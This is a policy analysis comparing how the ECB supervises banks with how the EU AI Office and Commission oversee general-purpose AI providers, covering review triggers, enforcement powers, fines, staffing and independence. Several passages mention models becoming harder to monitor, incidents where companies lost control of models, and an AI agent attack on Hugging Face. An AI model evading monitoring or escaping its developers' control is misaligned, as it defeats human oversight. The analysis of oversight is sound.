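Arab48 reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The provider's duties do last that long, but the rules don't require the AI Office to review the provider's work at the same pace.

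The rules also become outdated. When the Code appeared, the chairs who had led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter recommended a regular review, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In the same statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, they warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The Office has since done some of this work. In November 2026 it presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

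### Waiting for an event or for a date

Event-driven review suits AI models because a single update can change their risk. If the provider gives Model A control of users' computers, the risk changes on the day of the update, and a review months later would come too late. The Code requires the provider to finish its new assessment before putting the updated model on the market. Bank supervisors have less need for event-driven review, because a loan portfolio rarely becomes much riskier in a single day.

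But the provider decides whether a triggering event has happened. Most triggers depend on a "material" change, so a provider could make ten small improvements in a year, judge each immaterial, and end up with a much more capable model. The six-month update catches these accumulated changes, but only for the provider's most capable models. Once the provider releases newer models, an older one may no longer belong to that group, and its regular assessment updates then stop. Criminals may still prefer the older model if its safeguards are weaker. By contrast, a bank can't leave an old loan out of its ICAAP just because it has since made bigger ones.

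Risks can also grow without any event. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, bought large amounts of long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost much of their value when rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning. A yearly review has a good chance of finding such a position before it causes trouble. At an AI provider, a slow risk might be a safety team that loses its best people over 18 months. No model release would reveal this. The yearly Framework assessment might, but the AI Office would not necessarily see it.

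A fixed review schedule ensures that supervisors examine a bank, but not that its problems are corrected. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had noticed weaknesses but, as the Federal Reserve later admitted, did not make the bank correct them quickly enough. Regular reviews also take a lot of effort to confirm what supervisors already believed, since most of the ECB's banks keep the same score from one year to the next. The multi-year approach is meant to reduce this effort for stable banks while keeping the yearly review.

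Another drawback of tying assessments to release dates is that the provider has to deliver its most important assessment when the pressure to launch is greatest. The EU has warned that competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. A review when no launch was imminent would leave more time for open-ended tests, and a bad result would not hold up a launch.

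The AI Office also asks questions in response to events. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents that had made headlines, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A yearly questionnaire might not have included such specific questions. However, the models of a provider that has had no public incident may be just as hard to monitor, and the AI Office has no fixed date by which it must question that provider.

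## What the supervisor can order, and how it can punish

Suppose ECB inspectors find that staff at the hypothetical bank skipped the yearly check of property values in 60 of 200 loan files, and the AI Office learns that a provider gave its model too few attempts at each test task. The ECB can order the bank to change how it works and to hold more capital until it does. The Commission has fewer ways to make the provider improve its procedures, but it can make the provider stop selling the model if the model itself looks dangerous.

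### How the ECB raises the pressure on a bank

Bank supervisors call a weakness a "finding" and the repair they ask for a "measure". *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026), an article in the ECB's newsletter, puts the number of open measures at about 12,000 at the end of 2025, or roughly 100 for each large bank. They range from very minor to very severe. The number fell by another 600 in the first part of 2026, and the ECB planned to begin a one-off review in October to drop or simplify the follow-up of measures that no longer matter much. The ECB may therefore stop following up on a minor repair that a bank has put off for years, although it still holds banks responsible for fixing every weakness.

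Many measures begin as recommendations without legal force. If the bank does not act on them properly or in time, the ECB can turn them into a binding decision. Article 16 of the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation lists what such a decision may require. Among other things, the ECB can order a bank to:

- improve its governance, its controls or its ICAAP, and present a plan with a deadline;
- hold more capital or more cash and easily sold assets;
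- restrict a line of business, or sell one whose risks are excessive;
- limit bonuses, keep its profits, or stop paying dividends;
- remove a member of its management body who does not meet the legal requirements for the post.

The ECB can go straight to a severe measure if a milder one would not be enough. It can also combine measures. In Forvis Mazars' *European Central Bank (ECB) interview*, the ECB said that capital requirements alone are not enough, so it also wants to tailor qualitative requirements to each bank after an inspection.

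Some requirements target a single weakness. In the 2026 review, the ECB set binding leverage requirements for 14 banks and gave five banks a non-binding recommendation, Reuters reported (Becker, 2026). The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with all its assets, without weighting them by risk. Under the risk-weighted rules, a bank could fill its balance sheet with government bonds weighted at 0% without needing more capital. The leverage ratio limits this, and a bank that relies heavily on borrowing may have to meet a higher ratio than others.

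The supervisors also determine how much banks may pay out in dividends, according to a November 2026 report by the news agency dpa-AFX. In an ordinary year, most of this influence is indirect. On top of the legal minimum and the Pillar 2 requirement, every bank must keep a buffer of at least 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The hypothetical bank, with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, needs €10.1 billion of capital before the buffer and €12.6 billion with it. A bank that uses up part of the buffer may keep operating, but the law caps its shareholder payouts, bonuses and some interest payments. As the buffer empties, the cap falls from 60% of the bank's eligible profits to 40%, 20% and then zero.

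Suppose the bank has €11.5 billion of capital, all of the highest quality. It then has €1.4 billion of its €2.5 billion buffer left, or 56%, and may pay out at most 40% of those profits. If the ECB raised its Pillar 2 requirement by another €500 million, only €900 million of the buffer would remain and the cap would drop to 20%. The ECB's judgment would then limit the shareholders' next dividend, although the bank had broken no rule.

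The ECB's power to remove managers is narrower. It can remove a director who no longer has the reputation, knowledge or time that the law requires, but not simply because the bank had a bad year. National authorities can also fine individual managers, and the ECB can ask those authorities to open proceedings.

The ECB can end a bank's right to take deposits by withdrawing its licence. This power covers every bank in the euro area, including the small ones that national authorities supervise. The grounds include false statements in the application and a failure to meet the conditions for the licence, which cover the owner's standing as well as the bank's capital. In 2018 the ECB withdrew the licence of Pilatus Bank in Malta, after American prosecutors had charged its chairman and owner with evading sanctions on Iran. The prosecutors later dropped the case.

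### Why the ECB does not have to prove a breach

Under Article 16, the ECB can order a bank to take measures in any of three situations:

- the bank breaches its legal requirements;
- the ECB has evidence that the bank is likely to breach them within the next 12 months;
- the ECB concludes in its review that the bank's procedures, capital and liquidity do not ensure that it manages and covers its risks soundly.

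Much of the ECB's influence comes from its power to act when a bank is unsound, even if the bank has broken no law. No law specifies how far property prices must fall in a bank's recession scenario. The hypothetical bank met its minimum of 8% and followed its own method, but the ECB could still decide that the method was too optimistic and set a requirement of 2.1%. It could do the same if the bank's loan files were unreliable. In either case, it would have to explain why the problem left the bank's risks badly managed or badly covered.

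Bank supervisors need a power like this because waiting for a breach often means acting too late. A bank's capital falls below the minimum only after it has made losses, and by then it may struggle to raise more. Rules also fall behind the business, so a bank can lose a great deal of money on a new product that no regulation mentions while complying with every rule.

Banks cannot know exactly what the ECB will accept, because "sound" is a matter of judgement and two supervisory teams may judge the same practice differently. The requirement to give reasons sets some limits on the ECB's discretion. In September 2020 the EU's General Court partly annulled decisions in which the ECB had told several French banks to deduct certain sums from their capital. The banks had promised these sums to deposit guarantee and bank rescue funds but had not yet paid them. The court accepted that the ECB could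 impose such a deduction even if a bank had broken no rules, but found that it had relied on the general risk of these promises without properly examining each bank's situation.

### Crédit Agricole: €7.55 million for 75 days

The ECB's penalty against the French bank Crédit Agricole shows how non-binding expectations can lead to a fine. The ECB published its expectations on climate and environmental risks in 2020, and a 2022 stress test showed that banks were slow to build these risks into their risk management. According to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*, in November 2022 the ECB sent banks letters that set deadlines. When banks missed the deadlines, it imposed binding requirements with a penalty for each day of delay.

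Crédit Agricole received such a decision on 8 February 2024 and had until 31 May to improve how it identified the material climate and environmental risks that it faced or might face. Every ICAAP begins with the same task, the risk inventory. The bank failed to comply for 75 full days, according to the ECB's notice *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026). On 3 February 2026 the ECB set the total penalty at €7,551,050, or about €100,700 a day.

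The ECB penalised the bank for disobeying the decision. Departing from the ECB's published expectations would not have been enough. The duty to carry out an ICAAP binds banks through national law, and the ECB generally cannot fine a bank directly for breaking that law. It has to ask the national authority to open proceedings. But if the ECB first imposes the duty in its own decision, it can punish a breach of that decision itself. Mondaq's *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests* similarly says that the ECB does not punish a bank for a poor stress test result, but can punish one that ignores the follow-up requirements.

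The penalty was small for a bank that earns billions of euros a year. It came more than five years after the ECB first stated its expectations, and almost 18 months after the 75 days had run out. This looks slow and mild as punishment, but the penalty may have been more effective at getting the work done. Such a penalty grows daily until the bank complies, for up to six months, according to a summary of the rules by the law firm Jones Day. This one stopped growing after 75 days, which suggests that the bank then did what the ECB wanted. The ECB had already imposed a penalty of this kind in November 2025 for a late assessment of climate risks.

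### What the Commission can demand from an AI provider

The Commission's powers to order changes are in one short article, *Article 93* of the AI Act. The table follows its text and adds fines and interim measures from other provisions.

| Step | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Demand that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The demand must be necessary and appropriate |
| Demand measures that reduce a risk | An evaluation of the model that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
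| Make the provider's commitments binding | A structured dialogue in which the provider of a model with systemic risk offers them |
| Restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market | Urgency because of a risk of serious damage, and a first finding that the provider has broken the Act |
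| Impose a fine | Intention or negligence |

Measures under Article 93 are called requests, but a provider that does not comply with one can be fined. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may, but need not, start a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer a solution.

The first row of the table covers only Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 contains the general duties, such as documentation, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The duties on systemic risk are in Article 55, so for systemic risk the Commission has to use its power to demand mitigation measures, which depends on an evaluation of the model.

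This resembles the ECB's power to act on unsoundness in that the Commission does not have to prove that the provider broke a rule. A serious and substantiated concern is enough. If its evaluators got past the hypothetical provider's safeguards and obtained working attack code, the Commission could demand better filters even if the provider had followed its Framework exactly. The Act does not define how serious or well supported the concern must be. One successful attack in 50 attempts might be enough for a model that can find unknown flaws in power grids, but not for one that hackers could easily replace with another.

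But the concern has to come from testing the model. If a whistleblower reported that managers routinely overruled the provider's safety team, while the current model passed every test, the Commission could not demand mitigation measures. Evaluating the model would not reveal the problem. A bank supervisor could treat the same kind of problem at a bank as unsound and order a change before anything went wrong.

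The Commission has two ways around this. The duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks is broad, so the Commission could argue that a provider with such weak controls has broken it, and impose a fine. It would have to prove both a breach and intention or negligence, and the AI Act's article on fines does not let it order a particular reform. The Commission could also threaten to restrict the model until the provider reorganises its safety team. The Act's wording allows this, but the Commission would have to show that such a drastic step was proportionate to a problem in the provider's management.

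Article 93 sets fewer written conditions for taking a model off the market, its harshest measure, than for demanding better filters. But the general principles of EU law bar the Commission from going further than necessary, so it would probably need at least as much evidence to defend a recall in court as to defend a milder demand.

A provider can also settle a matter by offering a commitment, such as a promise to give a model's most dangerous abilities only to vetted customers. The Commission can make the commitment binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks it, the Commission can reopen the proceedings under its implementing regulation. The amended Act expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment about an AI system, but its list of offences for model providers does not mention commitments. The Commission could still demand the same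 measure under Article 93 and fine the provider if it refused.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, including a ban on releasing a model. The Act's articles on models do not spell out this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set the procedure for evaluations and fines, so a provider could argue in court that rules on procedure cannot create a new kind of ban. The Commission might reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale, and that the regulation only sets out how it does so in an emergency.

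### The provider's right to answer

Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product inspections. The authority must give exact reasons for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

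The Commission follows a separate procedure for fines. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings in up to 50 pages, with evidence attached. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives after its deadline, but the provider can ask for an extension before then. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and unsatisfactory answers could lead to this procedure.

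The provider's staff cannot see the Commission's full file. They receive every document that the findings cite, with other companies' business secrets removed. Only lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider may read the full file, and they may not pass on its contents. Until three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor. These limits protect, for example, a small software company that complained about the provider's model. But the provider's engineers, who know the model best, may have to rely on outside experts to find the mistake in someone else's test. Internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel remain closed.

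A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the court unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it may cancel, reduce or increase them. The possibility of an increase makes it slightly riskier to appeal just to get a fine reduced. For other decisions, such as a recall, the court checks whether the Commission acted lawfully, and it can annul the decision but not replace it with a milder one. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, so a provider that wanted to keep selling a recalled model during the case would have to ask the court to suspend the recall.

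Banks, like model providers, can challenge supervisory decisions in the EU courts, but they can also ask the ECB for an internal review. An administrative board of independent experts examines the decision and gives an opinion. The Supervisory Board then prepares a new draft decision, which can confirm, change or withdraw the original. The AI Act sets up no such board for model providers, so they have to go to court, and a judgment could easily take longer than the model stays on sale.

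### Three per cent and ten per cent

The Commission can fine a provider that infringes the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

The ECB can fine the bank up to 10% of its turnover, which here is €3 billion. According to Mondaq, there is a second limit of twice the profit the bank made, or the losses it avoided, through the breach. This limit would exceed €3 billion only if the breach had been worth more than €1.5 billion to the bank.

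The ECB can charge a bank up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. On turnover of €30 billion a year, the limit is about €4.1 million a day, or about €750 million over six months. Crédit Agricole paid an average of about one fortieth of that daily limit. Mondaq gives a limit of €10,000 a day, but that figure comes from the ECB's general rules on sanctions. The ECB's notice on Crédit Agricole cites Article 4a of those rules, which sets the higher limit for bank supervision.

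The AI Act does not allow daily penalties against model providers, even after the 2026 amendment. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions one in its time limits, but neither text gives the Commission the power to impose one. An authority cannot punish a company without a clear legal basis.

The new daily penalties apply to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* caps them at 5% of average daily turnover, as in banking, but sets no maximum duration. The Office can use them to make a company answer questions, admit inspectors, keep binding commitments or obey an order to correct a fault. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* adds that the Office may order the company to keep documents and may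 recover the costs of its work on a breach. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for some systems, including those that financial firms, the police and the courts use.

| Firm with €30 billion turnover | ECB: bank | Commission: AI model | AI Office: AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for most breaches | €3 billion, or twice the gain | €900 million | €900 million |
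| Highest fine for misleading information | €3 billion, or twice the gain, if it breaches an ECB decision or EU regulation | €900 million | €300 million |
| Daily penalty | €4.1 million, for up to six months | None | €4.1 million |

The company behind a popular chatbot may therefore face different sanctions for similar conduct. If it refuses to hand over the chatbot's safety records, the Office can order it to provide them and charge a penalty for each day of delay. If it refuses to hand over test results for the underlying model, the Commission can only fine it, after sending its findings and allowing at least 21 days for a reply. The daily penalty is the stronger deterrent for a company that wants to withhold its results for three months.

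Actual fines are hard to predict from the limits. In setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or the Code. The Act does not specify whether a commitment under the Code should reduce the fine for a provider that tried to keep it or increase the fine for one that broke it, though both would be reasonable.

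### What the Commission lacks

The Commission has no equivalent of the Pillar 2 requirement, because the AI Act contains no financial requirement that the Commission could raise slightly for a provider with weak controls.

The Commission also has no power over managers. The head of a bank who repeatedly ignores warnings may lose the job, but if the head of an AI company does the same, the Commission can only fine the company, at its shareholders' expense. The company's board might dismiss the person responsible, but the Commission cannot require this. The difference matters most when a founder controls the votes and can keep the job even if other shareholders are angry.

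An AI provider needs no licence, so the Commission cannot refuse market entry to a company whose plans look reckless. Its closest equivalent power is the urgent ban in the implementing regulation. To use it, the Commission has to learn of the danger, then show that the provider appears to have broken the Act and that waiting would risk serious damage. A bank, by contrast, has to convince the ECB before it gets a licence, and the ECB can refuse if it has serious doubts about the bank's managers or business plan.

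### Taking a model off the market

The Commission's strongest measure, taking a model off the market, could cost a provider far more than the maximum fine. If the provider with €30 billion of turnover makes a quarter of it in the EU, all with one model, it takes in €7.5 billion a year there, or about €20.5 million a day. If the model were off the market for 44 days, the lost revenue would equal the highest possible fine. Customers would also have switched to other models, and some would not come back.

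The ECB can also restrict a bank's business, or end it by withdrawing the bank's licence. But a bank is difficult to close because its depositors need their money, its borrowers depend on their credit lines, and other banks may have lent to it. The authorities therefore have to plan how to pay out or transfer deposits before they close it. An AI provider can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the provider's own computers, and customers may be able to move to a competitor's model the same day. This makes a threat to shut down a model more credible than a threat to close a bank.

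Withdrawing a model is still disruptive, because a hospital or a software company may have built its product around it, and a replacement can give different answers to the same question. The Commission would also have to defend the measure against a company that loses millions of euros a day and can afford good lawyers. It can limit the damage by restricting the model instead, for example by letting existing users continue while barring new customers or removing access to the most dangerous functions.

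The power works only on copies that the provider controls. Some companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model. The Commission could make such a company remove the files from its website, but it could not get back copies that users had already downloaded. Its order also applies only to the EU market, so a provider could keep selling the model in other countries, where criminals could use it to attack a company in Europe.

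## Staff, expertise and independence of the two supervisors

The power to fine a provider or withdraw its model is of little use unless the AI Office's staff can tell a weak risk assessment from a sound one. The ECB has had more than ten years to recruit staff with this skill for bank supervision, and the banks pay for them. The AI Office was set up in 2024 and depends on the EU budget.

### What bank supervision costs

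The ECB spent €689.8 million on bank supervision in 2025, according to its annual report, and recovers this from the banks. Its *Total annual fees* explains that the ECB bills every supervised bank once it knows its actual costs for the year. The large banks pay 95.5% of the total, and their fees average 0.19% of their administrative expenses and depreciation. The ECB also took in €28.5 million from penalties in 2025, but it recorded this money separately and does not count it towards the fees, so supervisors cannot enlarge their budget by punishing a bank.

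The large banks' share of the cost was €659 million, or about €5.8 million for each of the 113 groups the ECB supervised at the start of 2025. Assuming one employee costs the ECB between €300,000 and €450,000 a year, including offices, computers and shared services, that would pay for roughly 13 to 19 people per group. This excludes the national authorities' staff, who do much of the work in the Joint Supervisory Teams. Resources also varied widely between teams, as Eurofi's *Diversity of the EU banking sector* (2026) describes, because seven of the 112 groups the ECB supervised in early 2026 were banks of global importance, while many others operated in a single country.

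The ECB spends some of this money on work that the AI Office does not do. In 2025 it took 2,549 decisions on individual banks. Nearly half were about the suitability of managers and directors, and only 4% came from the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP).

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which assessed euro-area supervision in 2025, called the ECB a highly capable supervisor but found its resources stretched, particularly for approving banks' internal models and checking their IT risks. The ECB's Governing Council had frozen the number of posts from 2023, except for new or expanded tasks. More than half of the national authorities could not supply all the staff they had promised for off-site supervision. For a time, a few Joint Supervisory Teams worked almost exclusively on climate risks. The budget ceiling for 2026 is €706.7 million, only 0.4% higher than in 2025.

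### How many people supervise AI models

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38 people, and its regulation and compliance team had 34. Other counts differ slightly, with Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* giving 71 for the two teams together. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen put the safety team at more than 40 in an answer to the European Parliament. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

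The number of supervised firms is less certain than the number of staff, so the table gives staff per firm for both 5 and 15 firms, the ends of the range that the Code's drafting chairs assumed.

| Staff counted | Per provider, if there are 5 | Per provider, if there are 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 on enforcement, SaferAI's estimate | 7 | 2 |
| 72 in the two teams | 14 | 5 |
| 110, if the EU funds 38 more posts | 22 | 7 |

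The lower figures are probably more accurate, because the compliance team also deals with providers whose models carry no systemic risk. The August requests for information alone went to more than 30 companies. The Office also has to supervise AI systems such as chatbots. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk should eventually make the number of providers clearer.

The last row of the table depends on posts that the Office did not yet have when enforcement began. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which still needed approval in the EU's 2027 budget. Politis expects about 40 contract positions to become available during 2027.

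The AI Act sets no annual supervisory fee for model providers, so the Office has to compete for these posts with everything else the EU pays for. By contrast, the Commission charges very large online platforms such a fee under the Digital Services Act. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, judged the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The think tank recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the present number in the two teams.

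Hiring is difficult partly because AI companies can pay researchers far more than the Commission does. When the AI Office had just over 125 staff, it was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But it had hired 27 technology specialists and attracted people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety team had a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

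### Knowledge from outside

The Commission also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, including the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core supervisory work in 2025 alone.

The AI Office needs less computing power of its own than the scale of the models suggests, because the Commission can demand to test a model on the provider's computers if it runs only there. If anyone can download a model's parameters, the Office may have to run the model itself to find out what it does after someone removes its safeguards.

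The largest group of outside experts is the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed. They alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. Their fields include cyber offence, the security of providers and the measurement of computing power (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Most members work in academia. Several come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

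A panel member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Members' declarations of interest are public, which helps in cases the rule may not settle, such as that of a professor whose university takes research money from an AI company. A drawback of the rule is that members cannot test models under contract to their providers for two years.

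The panel met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of their models, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that help to build their successors. It can advise the Office on such questions, which the staff may lack the time or knowledge to assess themselves. But its members have other jobs, so they cannot replace officials who read every Model Report and notice what has changed since the last one.

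Verdict reported that Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was appointed Lead Scientific Adviser in the AI Office. In that role he can help decide which tests the Office runs. The Commission's November list of panel members also includes him. If he holds both positions, he belongs to the Office and to the independent panel that is supposed to warn it.

The AI Office can also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department the office belongs to. Before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed European politicians.

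### Who chooses and pays the checkers

The Code requires external evaluators, whom the provider finds and normally pays. The provider can do without them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search fails, the provider must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

Banks have long had a similar arrangement, in which shareholders appoint an outside auditor to check the bank's accounts and the bank pays for the audit.

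| Outside expert | Chosen by | Paid by | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator under the Code | Provider | Normally the provider | Provider |
| Auditor of a bank's accounts | Bank's shareholders | Bank | Shareholders, with a duty to warn the supervisor |
| Consultant to the ECB | ECB | ECB, out of the banks' fees | ECB |
| Expert testing a model for the Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |

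Auditors risk losing clients they annoy, so EU law limits a bank's influence over its auditor. A bank generally has to change its audit firm after ten years, although countries may allow longer. The firm is barred from selling the bank many kinds of consulting, and national authorities inspect the firm's work. The firm must also report promptly to the supervisor if it finds a serious breach of the rules or doubts that the bank can continue in business.

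An AI evaluator faces the same temptation, with fewer rules to counter it. Suppose the hypothetical provider hires a small firm to attack its model's safeguards, and the contract provides half the firm's income. If the firm succeeds, the provider may have to delay the release and may hire a more lenient firm next time. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable expertise and security, but no authority licenses or inspects them, and they have no duty to warn the AI Office. The Office does receive any available evaluators' reports with the Model Report, so a provider would break its commitments by hiding a bad result.

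As a partial remedy, the Code also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators do not depend on the provider for a fee, but the provider still chooses them under its own published criteria.

Evaluators have one advantage over auditors in that they can test a danger directly, for example by getting working attack code out of a model. Auditors mainly check whether a bank's accounts are right, and a bank with correct accounts can still be taking foolish risks.

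### What supervisors know

Bank supervisors have learned much of what they know from failures. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirements in 2007 but collapsed when investors stopped renewing its short-term funding. In addition to capital, international rules now require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a similar loss of funding. After each such failure, supervisors can check hundreds of other banks for the same weakness.

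According to its account of its recent reforms, the ECB spent its first decade as a bank supervisor turning supervisory experience into written methods. In the IMF's view, this makes supervision thorough but burdensome and slow to adapt, and banks' scores vary too little over time and from bank to bank. Extensive experience can also make supervisors expect the next crisis to resemble the last one.

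AI evaluators have much less evidence to work with. In July 2026, Soares described the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, by an agent running on two OpenAI models, as the first reported case of its kind. One incident cannot show how often such attacks will happen, or whether the next will look similar. Touzet warned the Office against neglecting biological risks and loss of control simply because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

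Tests also become less useful as models improve. If the hypothetical provider's next model solves 99 of the 100 cyberattack tasks, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat better model from a far better one, and someone has to write harder tasks. Comparing providers also helps less when there are so few of them.

There is also less agreement on what makes a good AI supervisor than on what makes a good bank supervisor. The IMF assessed the ECB against the Basel Core Principles, an international standard for bank supervision, and listed where it fell short. AI supervision has no comparable standard. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to start more modestly, by building the capacity to verify what providers report, for example about computing power and test results.

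### Independence from governments and companies

EU law forbids members of the ECB's Supervisory Board to seek or take instructions from governments, other EU institutions or anyone else when they supervise banks. The IMF found that the ECB's status and organisation protect its supervisors from industry and government pressure. It also warned that some politicians and companies want financial regulators to consider the competitiveness of European finance, which could weaken the focus on safety. The independence of national authorities depends partly on national law, and the latest EU banking directive tightens the rules on this and on their staff's conflicts of interest, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory Monitoring*.

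The ECB must still account for its work, and the chair of its Supervisory Board attended three regular public hearings in the European Parliament in 2025. It also monitors staff who leave for the industry. That year it temporarily barred one departing employee from taking a new job, and in six other cases took steps such as reassigning work or cutting off access to files. AI Office staff are covered by the EU's general staff rules, which require officials to notify their institution of new jobs for two years after they leave.

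The EU treaties also require the Commission to be independent, and commissioners may not take instructions from any government. But the Commission is a political body that proposes laws, promotes European industry and negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU. According to the Commission's page on the AI Office, the Office has units for robotics, innovation and health alongside its supervisory units. The ECB both supervises banks and sets interest rates, but it restricts the flow of confidential information between the two functions and requires each to show that it needs the other's data. The AI Act requires no such separation within the Office.

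Trade makes the conflict worse. After the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI providers are American, so the Commission has to decide whether to fine or restrict them while dealing with a government that may respond with tariffs on European cars or steel. Researchers and campaigners urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new AI powers "with confidence and resolve", because they expected the first months to shape enforcement for years.

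Successful pressure on the AI Office would be hard to detect. An openly reduced fine would attract attention, but the Office can also decide not to request a document or test a model, and no one outside would know. Unusual leniency at the ECB would be at least partly visible in the published capital requirements.

### The case for the Commission

The Commission's defenders can point to its decades of enforcing competition law against the largest American companies, including a €4.34 billion fine on Google in 2018, during Trump's first term. It fined Google again in 2026, although his administration had been attacking EU digital rules. The Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act within a month of gaining its new powers, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. There is no public evidence that American pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act, but fewer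 than four months of enforcement is too short to prove that it has not.

The Commission's trade role may also protect the AI rules. If the United States imposed tariffs in response to a fine, the Commission could negotiate or propose countermeasures under the EU's law against economic coercion, while a small independent AI regulator could do neither. An independent agency would also have limited discretion, because the EU courts restrict how much legislators can give to bodies that the treaties do not establish. The ECB avoids this limit because the treaties allow governments to give it supervisory tasks. Voters also have some control over the Commission, since the European Parliament can force all the commissioners to resign.

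Defenders of the AI Office can argue that comparing its staff numbers directly with the ECB's is unfair. A banking group may consist of many companies, and the 112 large groups contain 823 licensed banks, while an AI provider may have only a few advanced models. The Office can also concentrate its staff on the few companies that matter most, as Touzet recommends. It prefers dialogue to formal demands, and a company that cooperates takes up less of its time than one that fights every request.

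These arguments are a stronger response to the charge that the Commission cannot act independently than to the concern that it has too few staff. To concentrate on a few providers, the Commission must know which ones are dangerous, and dialogue works best when its officials understand the model nearly as well as the provider's engineers.

### Supervising companies on another continent

Most banks supervised by the ECB are based in the euro area. A foreign bank needs the ECB's authorisation to open a subsidiary there, and the ECB supervises the subsidiary directly if it is large enough. The subsidiary has its own capital and management within the ECB's reach. If a foreign bank opens only a branch, the branch remains under national supervision. The IMF criticises this arrangement because banks can shift business to whichever form suits them. The ECB also carries out about 30 on-site inspections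 outside the euro area each year. It has cooperation agreements with many foreign authorities, but had not concluded one with China by 2025.

An American AI provider can sell its model in the EU without a subsidiary there. It must appoint a representative, but its engineers, its computers and the people who decide on a release may all be in California. McNeil notes that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. That power covers only AI systems and is harder to use when the staff are overseas.

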